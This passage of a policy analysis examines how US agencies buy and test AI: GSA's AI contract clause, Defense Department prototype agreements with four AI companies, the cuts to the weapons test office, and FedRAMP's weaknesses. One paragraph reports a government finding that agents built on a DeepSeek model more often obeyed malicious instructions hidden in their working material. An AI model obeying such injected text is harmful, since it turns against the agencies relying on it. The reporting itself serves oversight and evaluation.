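| Political neutrality | No "ideological dogmas" or intentional partisan judgments | No intentional partisan judgments, even through training data or instructions | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective |
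| Government's right to suspend use | Until the company fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Seller's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

The cap depends on the order's value, so the government could get at most $375,000 on a $1.5 million order but only 25 cents on a one-dollar order.

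It is unclear whether the limit on refusals remains, since Will doesn't mention it among the final changes. It probably does, because GSA kept it in June despite narrowing the surrounding license.

### Whether the clause is in force

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, so it remains GSA policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. Contracting officers may choose to add it to existing contracts.

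GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on November 6 in an update called Refresh 34, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA normally applies such changes to existing contracts through a "mass modification", which the law blog Inside Government Contracts describes as a way to keep every Schedule contract's terms consistent. It is unclear whether GSA issued Refresh 34 on time or whether Carahsoft's contract now includes the clause.

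The clause took effect too late to matter much for the first one-dollar deals. ChatGPT's deal had ended 19 days earlier, and Claude's had less than two weeks left. The clause will matter more for metered orders, and for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity if GSA adds it to the contracts through which agencies buy them.

### The case for governing AI by contract, and Tillipman's objections

The main argument for using contracts is that a buyer can set conditions on what it buys without waiting for Congress. GSA took about seven months to turn a public draft into policy. A contract can also settle practical details that a statute probably wouldn't, such as how an agency exports its chats or how soon a company must report that an update has made its model less accurate. OMB justifies its buying rules mainly as a way to preserve competition, avoid costly dependence on one seller and check that products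 work, which are ordinary customer concerns that contracts handle well.

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, objects that agreements between the government and individual companies are replacing laws on questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without public debate or a vote in Congress.

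She also thinks contracts are hard to enforce against the government. If a company believes an agency has misused its model, the company usually has to keep performing the contract and seek money later. Ending the contract doesn't undo the misuse. And if the contract allows "any lawful use", the government is normally the first to decide what is lawful.

Her argument is strongest for defense deals, her main subject. GSA published its standard clause in draft, and public comments clearly changed it, so it was debated more openly than a privately negotiated contract. But it shares some of the weaknesses she describes. GSA can rescind it, and companies that dislike it can try to sell to the government through other contracts, as some warned in August that they might. OMB's memoranda are no more durable. M-25-22 replaced a Biden administration memorandum on the same subject after only about six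 months.

Contracts are therefore a sensible way to protect an agency's data and its ability to change suppliers, because the agency has its own reasons to enforce those terms. They are much worse at protecting people outside the deal. Someone wrongly denied benefits by a caseworker who relied on a chatbot, for example, is not a party to the contract and generally can't enforce it. M-25-21 calls for a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, but OMB specifies that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so the person would have to rely on whatever appeal the benefits law already provides.

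## Other transactions: defense agreements outside procurement law

The Defense Department negotiated its 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI one company at a time, whereas GSA wrote a single clause for all companies that sell AI through its contracts. The department used other transaction (OT) authority, which lets the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper", as GAO put it in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The full texts of the four agreements don't appear to be public, so outsiders have to infer their terms from the statute, short award notices and spending records.

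### How the authority grew

Congress first authorized other transactions (OTs) in 1958, for NASA. In 1989 it gave the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, temporary authority to use OTs for research projects. Congress later made the authority permanent, extended it to the whole Defense Department and added prototypes and production. In 2017 it told the secretary of defense to prefer OTs for science, technology and prototyping programs where appropriate, according to notes to the US Code on the government's GovInfo site.

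The authority now has three parts, all in title 10 of the Code:

- Section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research, often on technology with both commercial and military uses. The department may pay in advance, which ordinary contracts generally can't allow. Certain information that companies submit is also exempt from public records requests for five years, as the text on GovInfo shows.
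- Section 4022 covers prototypes. The 2025 AI agreements are of this type.
- Section 4022(f) lets the department move from a successful prototype to production without a new competition.

### Who qualifies and who approves

PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* reproduces section 4022 as it stood in September 2026. The department may sign a prototype OT only if at least one of these conditions holds:

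- a nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost
- the senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OT

A company usually counts as "nontraditional" if, in the past year, it did no defense work under the full federal cost accounting standards, which are detailed rules on how contractors calculate and assign costs. Commercial sales are exempt from those standards, so even a large, established company can sell the Pentagon a great deal of software and still qualify. Microsoft, which GAO lists as nontraditional, received $1.7 billion through OTs between fiscal 2021 and 2024.

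Larger agreements need approval from more senior officials:

| Expected cost, with all options | Prototype | Follow-on production |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | No special finding | No special finding |
| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | The head of the contracting activity finds in writing that a condition above holds and that an OT is essential to the project's success | A senior acquisition official finds in writing that the award meets the rules and is essential to critical national security objectives, and tells Congress's defense committees at the time |
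| Over $500 million | The senior procurement executive finds that an OT is essential to critical national security objectives, and the committees get 30 days' notice | Same as for awards over $100 million |

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 made these approvals easier to get. Before that, the senior procurement executive had to approve prototypes in the middle band, and an under secretary of defense had to approve those in the top band.

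The fiscal 2026 act changed section 4022 only by correcting "Undersecretary" to "Under Secretary", but it widened two related powers. The first lets officials award follow-on production contracts without competition after a competitive general solicitation. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, it now covers all commercial products and services, not just "innovative" ones, though officials must still justify each award. The second is the authority to buy things for experiments, which the act also expanded, according to GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

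Section 821 may also help very large companies remain nontraditional. A company with billions of dollars in Pentagon contracts can keep the status if its research and development costs and its bidding costs stay below $1.1 million, according to *How Billion-Dollar Companies May Benefit From One Defense Bill Provision* (2026). That limit presumably applies only to costs charged to defense contracts, because large technology companies spend more than that on research.

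The rules may soon change again. The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill in July 2026, according to Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The committee chairman's draft, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027*, had a section headed "Amendment to Other Transaction Authority".

### From a problem to a production award

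One of the two usual ways for a company to enter the process is a commercial solutions opening, in which the department publishes a problem and invites companies to propose commercial answers. Companies typically send a short written brief, and the most promising ones give a pitch before the department asks for a full proposal. The result can be an ordinary contract or an OT (Nextgov/FCW, *NDAA*, 2026).

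The department can also send its request to a consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits organized around a field of technology. A management organization, usually a nonprofit, circulates the request among the members and handles the paperwork. A company has to join the consortium before it can compete.

Competition is required "to the maximum extent practicable" in either case, but the FAR's rules on formal requests for proposals and on choosing a winner don't apply. Officials can discuss draft terms with a company and revise them on the spot, which the FAR generally restricts while a competition is open. This saves time. One official told GAO that companies' proposals typically arrive one to two months after a request for an OT, compared with three to six months for a FAR contract. But the flexibility also leaves a losing company with fewer fixed rules for judging how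 it was treated.

OTs aren't always quick. Awards for the weapon programs GAO examined took from about one month to 16 months. The department's own guide calls it a myth that OTs are always faster, since every term is negotiable.

The agreement itself leaves out most of the standard protections:

| Protection | FAR contract | Prototype OT |
|---|---|---|
| Cost data | Certified cost data and cost accounting standards on large noncommercial contracts | Whatever the parties agree |
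| Data rights | Standard clauses, which depend largely on who paid for development | Negotiated |
| GAO access to company records | Standard on most noncommercial contracts | Required above $5 million, with exceptions |
| Ending the agreement | The government can terminate; the company generally can't | Some agreements let either side withdraw |
| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act | Whatever process the agreement sets out |
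| Protests | GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | Limited at both |

A FAR contract for a commercial chatbot wouldn't require certified cost data either, so the lack of it under an OT matters less for an AI company than it might seem from the table. It matters more when the government pays the company to build something new, such as an agent for planning repairs. Under a noncommercial FAR contract, the department could demand to see what the work cost, while under an OT it has to negotiate for that information.

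Data rights matter more. Suppose OpenAI's engineers build software that connects a model to the military's maintenance records. If the department owns that software or can freely reuse it, it can later replace the model with Claude or Gemini. If OpenAI keeps the rights, the department may have to pay for the same work twice. An OT allows either result, so the government could get better terms than a standard commercial license offers, but it has to ask for them before it depends on the product.

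GAO's access to records also has gaps. An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally include an access clause, but the requirement doesn't cover a company that, in the year before the agreement, signed no other agreement allowing a government audit. The head of the contracting activity can also waive the clause after notifying Congress and GAO. GAO's access ends three years after the final payment. Procurement ethics rules still apply as they would to a contract.

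The company then builds and demonstrates the prototype, usually for payments tied to milestones. Independent operational testing isn't automatic, as the next section explains. The department can move to production without another competition only if it chose the company competitively and the company "successfully completed" the prototype. The statute doesn't define success. Under the department's guide, a project counts as successful if it met its main technical goals or the measures in the agreement, or if it produced an unexpectedly good result. The officials who ran the project can therefore largely decide whether it succeeded.

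The production award can be another OT or a FAR contract, and section 4022 doesn't limit its size relative to the prototype. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production OT worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, then scaled the program back after hardware and software problems. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion, a small fraction of the ceiling but still a lot for a headset that needed a redesign, and was planning a new competition for the redesigned version.

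### What GAO and the courts can review

GAO hears protests about procurement contracts, so it generally doesn't review which company wins an OT or how the department scored the proposals. It does review whether the department had the legal power to use an OT.

GAO's 2018 decision in *Oracle America, Inc.* is the main example of a company winning on that point. The Army had signed a prototype OT worth a few million dollars with REAN Cloud to move some of US Transportation Command's software to commercial cloud services. In early 2018, without holding a new competition, the Army announced a follow-on production OT worth up to $950 million. The department soon cut the ceiling to $65 million. Oracle, a rival seller of cloud services, protested.

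GAO ruled for Oracle on two grounds. The prototype agreement lacked the provision for follow-on production that the statute required, and REAN hadn't completed the prototype, because work the Army had added was still under way. GAO recommended that the Army end the production agreement and either hold a competition or justify not doing so.

Congress has since weakened the first ground. A 2022 amendment allows a follow-on award even if the original request for proposals didn't explicitly mention one, and a 2024 amendment allows several separate production awards from one prototype agreement. The department would still be safer mentioning production in the agreement itself. The requirement to complete the prototype remains, but the department can now treat one finished project within a consortium as complete while others continue.

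Companies that object only to the selection have been less successful. In 2019 GAO dismissed a protest from MD Helicopters, which the Army had not chosen to develop a prototype scout aircraft, because the company was challenging the selection rather than the Army's authority to use an OT. If a request for proposals makes clear that the department plans to use an OT, a company also normally has to object before proposals are due, while it still hopes to win.

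The Court of Federal Claims can hear disputes "in connection with a procurement", and its judges have disagreed about whether that covers disputes over OTs. In 2019 the court refused to hear SpaceX's challenge to Air Force agreements for developing rockets. It reasoned that the agreements were separate from the later competition to buy launches, and sent the case to a federal district court in California, where SpaceX lost.

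The court took a broader view in *Hydraulics International v. United States* (2022), about a prototype power unit for Army helicopters. The Army planned to buy production units from the winner without another competition, so the judge found a close enough connection to a procurement to hear the case, though Hydraulics International lost on the merits. A company challenging a prototype OT therefore has a better chance of getting a hearing if the department plainly intends to buy the finished product.

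A rival of the four AI companies couldn't have gone to GAO in 2025 to argue that its own model was better. It might have argued that a chatbot already on sale isn't a prototype, but probably only before proposals were due. A large follow-on production award would give it a better opportunity, because it could question whether the department chose the original company competitively and whether that company completed a prototype.

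### The four AI agreements

All four 2025 awards were prototype OTs. The Department of Defense announced OpenAI's in June, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) covers the other three in almost identical words. Each notice lists a value of $200 million, an estimated completion date of July 2026, and work to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both combat and office use. The department initially committed $1,999,998 to each award from its research budget, for a total of just under $8 million, or 1 percent of the $800 million in the headlines.

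The notices don't mention xAI. They list an award to AIQ Phase LLC in San Francisco, whose agreement number follows directly after Anthropic's. The CDAO, the office that made the awards, named xAI as the fourth company the same day, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI took part. (The allegations about this award belong to the later section on favoritism.)

When OpenAI's award was announced, Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted its one-year schedule with other large Pentagon IT contracts, whose headline sums can be spread over as long as a decade. Judging by spending records, OpenAI's agreement now looks more like those contracts. HigherGov's records show that the department had extended the agreement to June 2027 but, by March 2026, nine months in, had committed only about $2 million, or about a hundredth of the advertised sum. The agreement's recorded potential value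 had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The records may be missing later additions.

The small recorded value makes it somewhat unclear which rules applied. The head of the contracting activity had to approve each agreement in writing if the department expected it to cost $200 million, but not if the department expected to spend $2 million. The expected cost also determines whether the agreements needed GAO's access clause, which has a $5 million threshold. The award notices suggest the higher figure. A cautious agreements officer would have followed the stricter rules, but no approval or access clause for these awards appears to be public.

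Records list OpenAI's agreement as competed through a "program solicitation", with significant nontraditional participation and no outside funding. So OpenAI met the first condition and didn't have to share the cost. HigherGov also lists Anthropic's agreement as competed. OpenAI's record gives the number of bidders as "not applicable", so it doesn't show how much competition there was. That could matter later, because the department can skip competition for production only if it used competitive procedures for the prototype.

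### Whether a product on sale can be a prototype

The companies openly said they already had products to sell. Anthropic cited its Claude Gov models and Claude for Enterprise when it announced its award. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI announced its contract and said at the same time that its products were available to purchase. A Google executive promised "agile, proven technology", which is a strange description of a prototype, in a statement quoted in Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

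The awards can still qualify as prototype projects, which section 4022 has defined since 2022 to include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", as well as a proof of concept for a business process. A model that anybody can buy is allowed as long as the use is new. OpenAI (2025) called its award a pilot. In 2022 Congress also widened the permitted purpose from helping "military personnel" to helping all Defense Department personnel, so a tool for civilian office staff can qualify.

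The CDAO's announcement suggests that the prototypes were supposed to be "agentic AI workflows" developed by the companies. An agent that checks a supply plan against fuel stocks and drafts changes could reasonably count as a prototype even if it runs on ordinary Gemini. The CDAO was separately giving military commands general access to chat models through an Army service that ran on software from Ask Sage, the company that would protest the one-dollar deals a month later. So the department had another way to provide ordinary chatbots and didn't need to call them prototypes.

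I think this statutory definition still excludes very little, because almost any first use of a commercial product in a military office could be called a "pilot". That doesn't show that the department misused the statute here.

Officials will have difficulty deciding whether a pilot succeeded. If thousands of people are already using a tool, officials could mistake that use for evidence of success, when it shows only that staff find the tool convenient.

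Tillipman also notes that OpenAI did not identify the type of agreement when it announced another Pentagon deal in February 2026. Reporting suggested that the recent AI deals were OTs. The type matters to both sides because the parties to an OT, unlike those to a FAR contract, have only the remedies they negotiated. This also affects how either side could enforce limits on surveillance or terms such as "any lawful use".

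### Spending and missing records

The four AI awards are a tiny part of a large system. The department's yearly OT commitments grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The recent totals below come from GAO, adjusted for inflation:

| Fiscal year | Prototypes | Share of prototype money through consortia | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $15.6 billion | 52% | $1.2 billion |
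| 2022 | $10.7 billion | 56% | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | $14.0 billion | 51% | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $16.1 billion | 43% | $2.1 billion |

The 2021 figure includes $3.4 billion that the Army committed in response to COVID-19. Excluding that amount, total OT spending rose by roughly a third over the period.

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made OTs part of the default approach for buying software, and an April executive order told the department to prefer them more widely. But GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their use by December. GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)* puts government-wide OT spending at $18.3 billion in fiscal 2025, slightly less than the year before.

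The department knows how much it spends on prototypes but much less about what comes of them. It tracks production OTs in the federal contract database but has no reliable way to find FAR production contracts that grew out of prototypes, so it asks staff to report them by hand. For fiscal 2023 they reported 48 such contracts, but GAO found that only seven fit that description and most of the rest were OTs.

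Consortium records have a similar problem. Of the 2,431 records GAO checked from fiscal 2023 and 2024, 395 named the management organization as the company doing the work. For some agreements, the database copies the original award's details into every later change, so officials can't enter the real recipient.

GAO recommended that the department track the production contracts systematically and report consortium members accurately. The department agreed, but GAO's online summary of the audit lists both recommendations as open. The AI agreements avoid the consortium problem because the department signed them directly with each company. The department could still lose track of what they lead to if a successful prototype is followed by a FAR contract and nobody records the connection.

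### Whether OTs reach companies that would otherwise stay away

The main argument for OTs is that good technology companies avoid ordinary defense contracts. They worry about losing intellectual property, waiting too long for an award and having to build an accounting system for a single customer. There is decent evidence for this. A contracting official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, told GAO that OTs had attracted and kept companies that wouldn't otherwise work with the agency. On two Army projects, nontraditional suppliers struggled with cost accounting rules when the work moved to FAR contracts, and one supplier's prime contractor eventually bought it.

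The spending figures are weaker evidence. About 94 percent of OT money from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went to agreements with significant nontraditional participation, but the department doesn't know how much of it the nontraditional companies received. A large arms maker can meet the participation rule by giving a nontraditional subcontractor an important role. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon were among the ten largest recipients and together received about $8.2 billion.

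This argument for OTs is even weaker for frontier AI. ChatGPT had been on Carahsoft's Schedule contract for a year before OpenAI signed its OT, and Claude joined the same contract in July 2025. Both companies were willing to sell to the government through FAR contracts, at least when a reseller handled the paperwork. But a reseller's price list is a poor way to buy months of engineering work on military problems, so an OT could offer something the Schedule doesn't.

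The department's officials often prefer FAR contracts once a project gets expensive. Of 18 weapon programs GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move from a prototype OT to a FAR contract for further development and production. Officials wanted more insight into costs and clearer rights to end a contract. One who had signed a production OT thought the government would have got a better deal under the FAR. Officials saw commercial products as better candidates for production OTs because the technical risk is lower. That reasoning would favor using production OTs for AI, but GAO examined only weapon programs, so its findings can't show whether it holds there.

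Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, argues that the government's more serious failure is that it doesn't secure enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial routes. An OT lets the department negotiate for better terms, such as usage logs, advance notice of model changes or help moving to a competitor. To do this well, it needs agreements officers who understand both AI and bargaining. Officials at one part of the department told GAO that they had already turned down some requests for production OTs because they didn't have enough experienced people to handle them.

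## Which tests the fast routes skip

Before the Defense Department can buy a new fighter jet in quantity, an official from outside the program must tell Congress whether the jet is fit for combat. That rule almost certainly didn't apply to the 2025 AI agreements, because it covers major weapon programs. The department can still choose to test AI the same way, but since May 2025 it has had far fewer independent staff to oversee such a test.

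### How the department tests a major weapon

Developmental testing comes first. Engineers, often including the contractor's own, check whether the system meets its specifications, such as the range at which a radar must detect aircraft. Operational testing follows, in which typical troops use the system in the field. A radar that passed every engineering test can still fail operational testing if its crew can't repair it in the rain.

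In 1971 Congress told the Defense Department to start reporting operational test results, according to the National Academies. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office). A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces that decision to scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam.

The main rule is section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It sets out this sequence:

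1. The Director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding.
2. The test takes place. The contractor's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do for the system in combat. Computer modeling or simulation alone doesn't count.
3. The Director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
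4. The defense secretary and Congress's defense committees get identical copies of the report. The secretary may attach comments.
5. Only then may the department decide on full production. Until that point it can build only a limited number.

Many systems must also pass realistic tests of whether they survive attack, under a neighboring section on GovInfo.

The Director has no veto, so the department can go ahead with a weapon that gets a bad report. If it puts a weapon into use early, the Director only has to report as soon as practicable. The office's power comes from giving Congress an opinion that the program's managers can't edit.

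### What the law exempts and what officials leave out

A program generally counts as major if the department expects to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research or billions on purchases. An AI agreement with a $200 million ceiling is too small to qualify, and an office chatbot isn't a weapon, whatever it costs. The rule also works by holding back mass production, but the department can expand a model's use from ten people to a million without manufacturing anything.

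| Route | What the law requires | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Major weapon program | Operational testing and a report before full production | How closely to test any AI inside the weapon, and whether to retest after an update |
| Middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding | No automatic report, because these programs don't count as major | Whether the Director oversees the program anyway |
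| Software pathway, a route for software that developers update continually | Usually no automatic report, for the same reason | How much to test with users, and whether the Director gets involved |
| Prototype OT | Depends on the program, since an OT is only a type of agreement | Whether to write independent testing into the agreement, and what counts as success |
| Commercial AI service | No operational test | Whether to run a pilot and how to judge it |

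Using an OT does not by itself exempt a program from section 4171. If the department developed a major missile under an OT, it would still need the Director's report before full production. AI prototypes fall outside the rule because they are usually too small, aren't weapons or never reach a production decision.

The Director can also designate other programs for oversight, which brings them under the rules on test plans and reports, so the lack of independent testing in the middle rows of the table is partly a choice. As of February 2026, the Director's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's action officers, who each follow particular programs, told GAO that the military services could use such routes to avoid testing. They were worried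 about incentives, and GAO's published summary doesn't name a program that avoided testing this way.

General-purpose models are hardest to classify when they are built into another system. Claude runs on classified networks inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for military intelligence and targeting. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that it was generating proposed targets in the 2026 campaign in Iran. A commercial product can thus influence where weapons land even if no one started a weapons program for it. Public records don't clearly show what operational testing, if any, the combined system went through.

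Civilian agencies have no equivalent of the Director and rely mainly on OMB's testing rule for high-impact uses.

### The May 2025 cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 service members. He also told the department to end the office's contractor support within seven days. In a memo quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. His spokesman said the change would return the office to its statutory role and place more trust in the services.

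Published accounts put the cut at between half and three-quarters because they start from different numbers. The office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. A cut from 126 civilian positions to 30 is 76 percent, while a cut from 94 people to 45 is 52 percent.

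Military Times reported that staffing had partially recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. But Hegseth's 30 civilians and 15 service members also total 45, so it's unclear how much of this was a recovery.

Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Even at $300,000 each, 96 civilian positions would cost less than $30 million, so most of the saving would have to come from contractors and other spending. A former senior defense official complained to DefenseScoop that the memo didn't explain the savings estimate or the choice of 30 people. The official also asked how the department would now test AI and autonomous systems, and warned that a smaller office could delay programs.

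Others expected less damage. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. This is plausible up to a point because the services have their own test organizations and still run most of the tests, but those organizations belong to the same services that want the weapons.

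GAO examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Action officers told its auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in areas they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor's work managing the data had stopped. GAO reported an increased risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented problems, but it did not identify a weapon that had done so.

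The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs to 173. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided it no longer needed to watch others. The shorter list didn't make up for the lost staff. The office had about 2.5 programs for each civilian before the cuts and would have almost six with 30 civilians, or nearly four with 45.

The most worrying change for AI may be that the office closed the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, as Military Times reported. New units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the rest. The cyber staff could help test whether an enemy can manipulate a model, but that wouldn't show whether the model gives good advice when nobody is attacking it.

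### What Congress and the office have done since

Congress objected to the cuts but hasn't reversed them. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Lawmakers also wanted a report within 60 days of passing the 2026 appropriations act on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not sent it by May 2026.

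In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions, including what analysis the cuts were based on and whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to drop. They also objected that the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website. The reports were unclassified, and the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. According to the watchdog group POGO, the department called the removal a security measure. The removal did little for security, because the files were still on the website on August 17, though without links to them, and POGO has since posted its own copies.

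In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade wrote that the office had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". By June the office was analyzing its staffing and workload in response to questions from Congress.

GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs. It also asked whether the Director has enough authority over staffing. The House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, who lost their senior executive rank in the reorganization. That rank had put them roughly level with a two-star general when they argued with the services. The House passed the bill 216 to 212 in July, but a Senate vote to take up that chamber's version failed, POGO reported in September.

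### New models within 30 days

Hegseth's AI strategy, issued on January 9, 2026, directs the CDAO, the department's AI office, to make companies' latest models available within 30 days of their public release. The strategy makes this a "primary procurement criterion", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret cloud.

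GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that, to save time, the strategy calls for more reciprocity between authorities to operate, so that one office can rely on another's security review. Tillipman quotes Hegseth's reasoning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

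For much office work he is probably right. An analyst who drafts emails with an 18-month-old model loses time every day, and can fix the occasional bad sentence before sending. Mistakes matter more when a model ranks targets or recommends how to move fuel during a battle, because they can kill people before anyone notices them. A 30-day goal leaves time for a serious test of a well-defined task, but only if somebody has prepared the test before the model comes out.

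### What the remaining checks measure

| Check | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service protects data, for example through encryption and access controls | Whether the model's answers are right |
| FedRAMP 20x, its faster track | A set of security indicators, with automated evidence where possible | The same, plus design flaws that no indicator covers |
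| Authority to operate | Whether an agency official accepts the risk of running a particular system | Accuracy, unless the official asks for it; local risks, if the agency relies on another's review |
| CDAO evaluations | How models perform, and where they fail, on selected military tasks | Tasks the office didn't select, and later versions of the model |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing center | Mainly security and dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons | Everyday accuracy in one agency's work |
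| The company's own tests | General ability, harmful answers and resistance to misuse | The agency's documents, instructions and staff, and anything the company prefers not to publish |

Suppose a Veterans Affairs hospital uses a chatbot to summarize patients' records, and one summary in 200 leaves out a drug allergy. The service could encrypt every file, block every intruder and pass every FedRAMP review, and still make this error. Only someone who compared the summaries with the records would find it.

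The CDAO has done some testing of this kind. In a medical exercise it described in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on tasks such as summarizing clinical notes, and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. Such exercises are much closer to operational tests than security reviews are. But the January strategy also requires the CDAO to get new models into use quickly, so it would be judging products it has been ordered to deliver, a conflict Congress made the Director independent to avoid.

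The Commerce Department's center is more detached from the purchase, but it answers different questions. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. That finding is relevant to an agency choosing an agent, but the agency still wouldn't learn from it whether the American models could process its benefit claims correctly.

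The company that makes a model usually tests it most thoroughly, because it can examine the model before release and has the most engineers, but it also wants to sell the model. Its published results are good for ruling out weak models, but a high score on a public exam is weak evidence that a model can handle a caseworker's files.

### FedRAMP's staff and its paid assessors

Security approval is the only check that nearly every cloud AI product has to go through, and it has weaknesses even as a security check. Using internal documents and interviews, ProPublica found that FedRAMP, the program that grants the approval, has roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Yet it has been approving products at a record pace, and former staff called it little more than a rubber stamp.

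FedRAMP also relies on outside firms to assess products, and the company seeking approval hires and pays them. An assessor that finds too many problems may lose its client. Aware of this, FedRAMP encouraged assessors to share concerns privately when they didn't want to put them in an official report. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict for assessors who meet professional standards. It told ProPublica that assessors should record problems formally so that the company can fix them.

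ProPublica's main example is GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and began using it. FedRAMP then started its own review, and its reviewers wanted diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still didn't have what they needed, and FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023.

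A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. The second team got through only two of the many services in the package, and wrote that it lacked confidence in assessing the system's overall security. FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies, largely because refusing would have disrupted agencies that already used it. According to a former reviewer, two assessors hired by Microsoft had privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. One of them, Kratos, denies this. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, and blames the dispute over diagrams on the lack of a clear standard.

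The same thing could happen with AI, because agencies can buy a chatbot while FedRAMP is still reviewing it. By the time a reviewer finds a serious problem, a whole department may depend on the product. ProPublica also warned that agencies often lack the resources to do thorough reviews themselves and end up trusting the companies and the assessors those companies pay.

FedRAMP began its 20x program in March 2025 to replace much of the paperwork with evidence that software can check, such as whether every administrator's account requires a second login step. Companies no longer need an agency to sponsor them, and in August 2025 FedRAMP began giving AI chat services priority. Automated checks are a real improvement for settings that change often, because they can run every day, while a written security plan goes out of date.

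It would have helped less with GCC High, where reviewers were trying to understand how a complicated system fitted together. An indicator can only confirm what somebody already knew to measure. GSA now describes FedRAMP's job as making sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, rather than deciding whether a service is secure enough. An agency that treats the authorization as a guarantee of security is therefore relying on a judgment FedRAMP doesn't claim to make.

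### Whether slow testing still makes sense

Supporters of fast fielding can argue that traditional testing is useless for AI. If companies replace their models every few months, a model will be out of use by the time an 18-month test ends, and troops will have gone without something better in the meantime. This is a convincing argument against running the full sequence of weapons tests for each new model.

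If a model changes three times a year, the department has reason to test more often rather than skip testing, because last year's results are a weaker guide to the version an agency has now. A quick comparison would have revealed the gap in recent knowledge when the State Department replaced Claude.

In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department make its weapon testing more iterative by involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and getting continual feedback from users. GAO said the department fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of them.

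Continuous evaluation of a chatbot could start with old cases from the agency's own work for which experts know the right answers. The agency would keep these cases secret from the company, test each new version on them and move staff to that version only if it still performs well.

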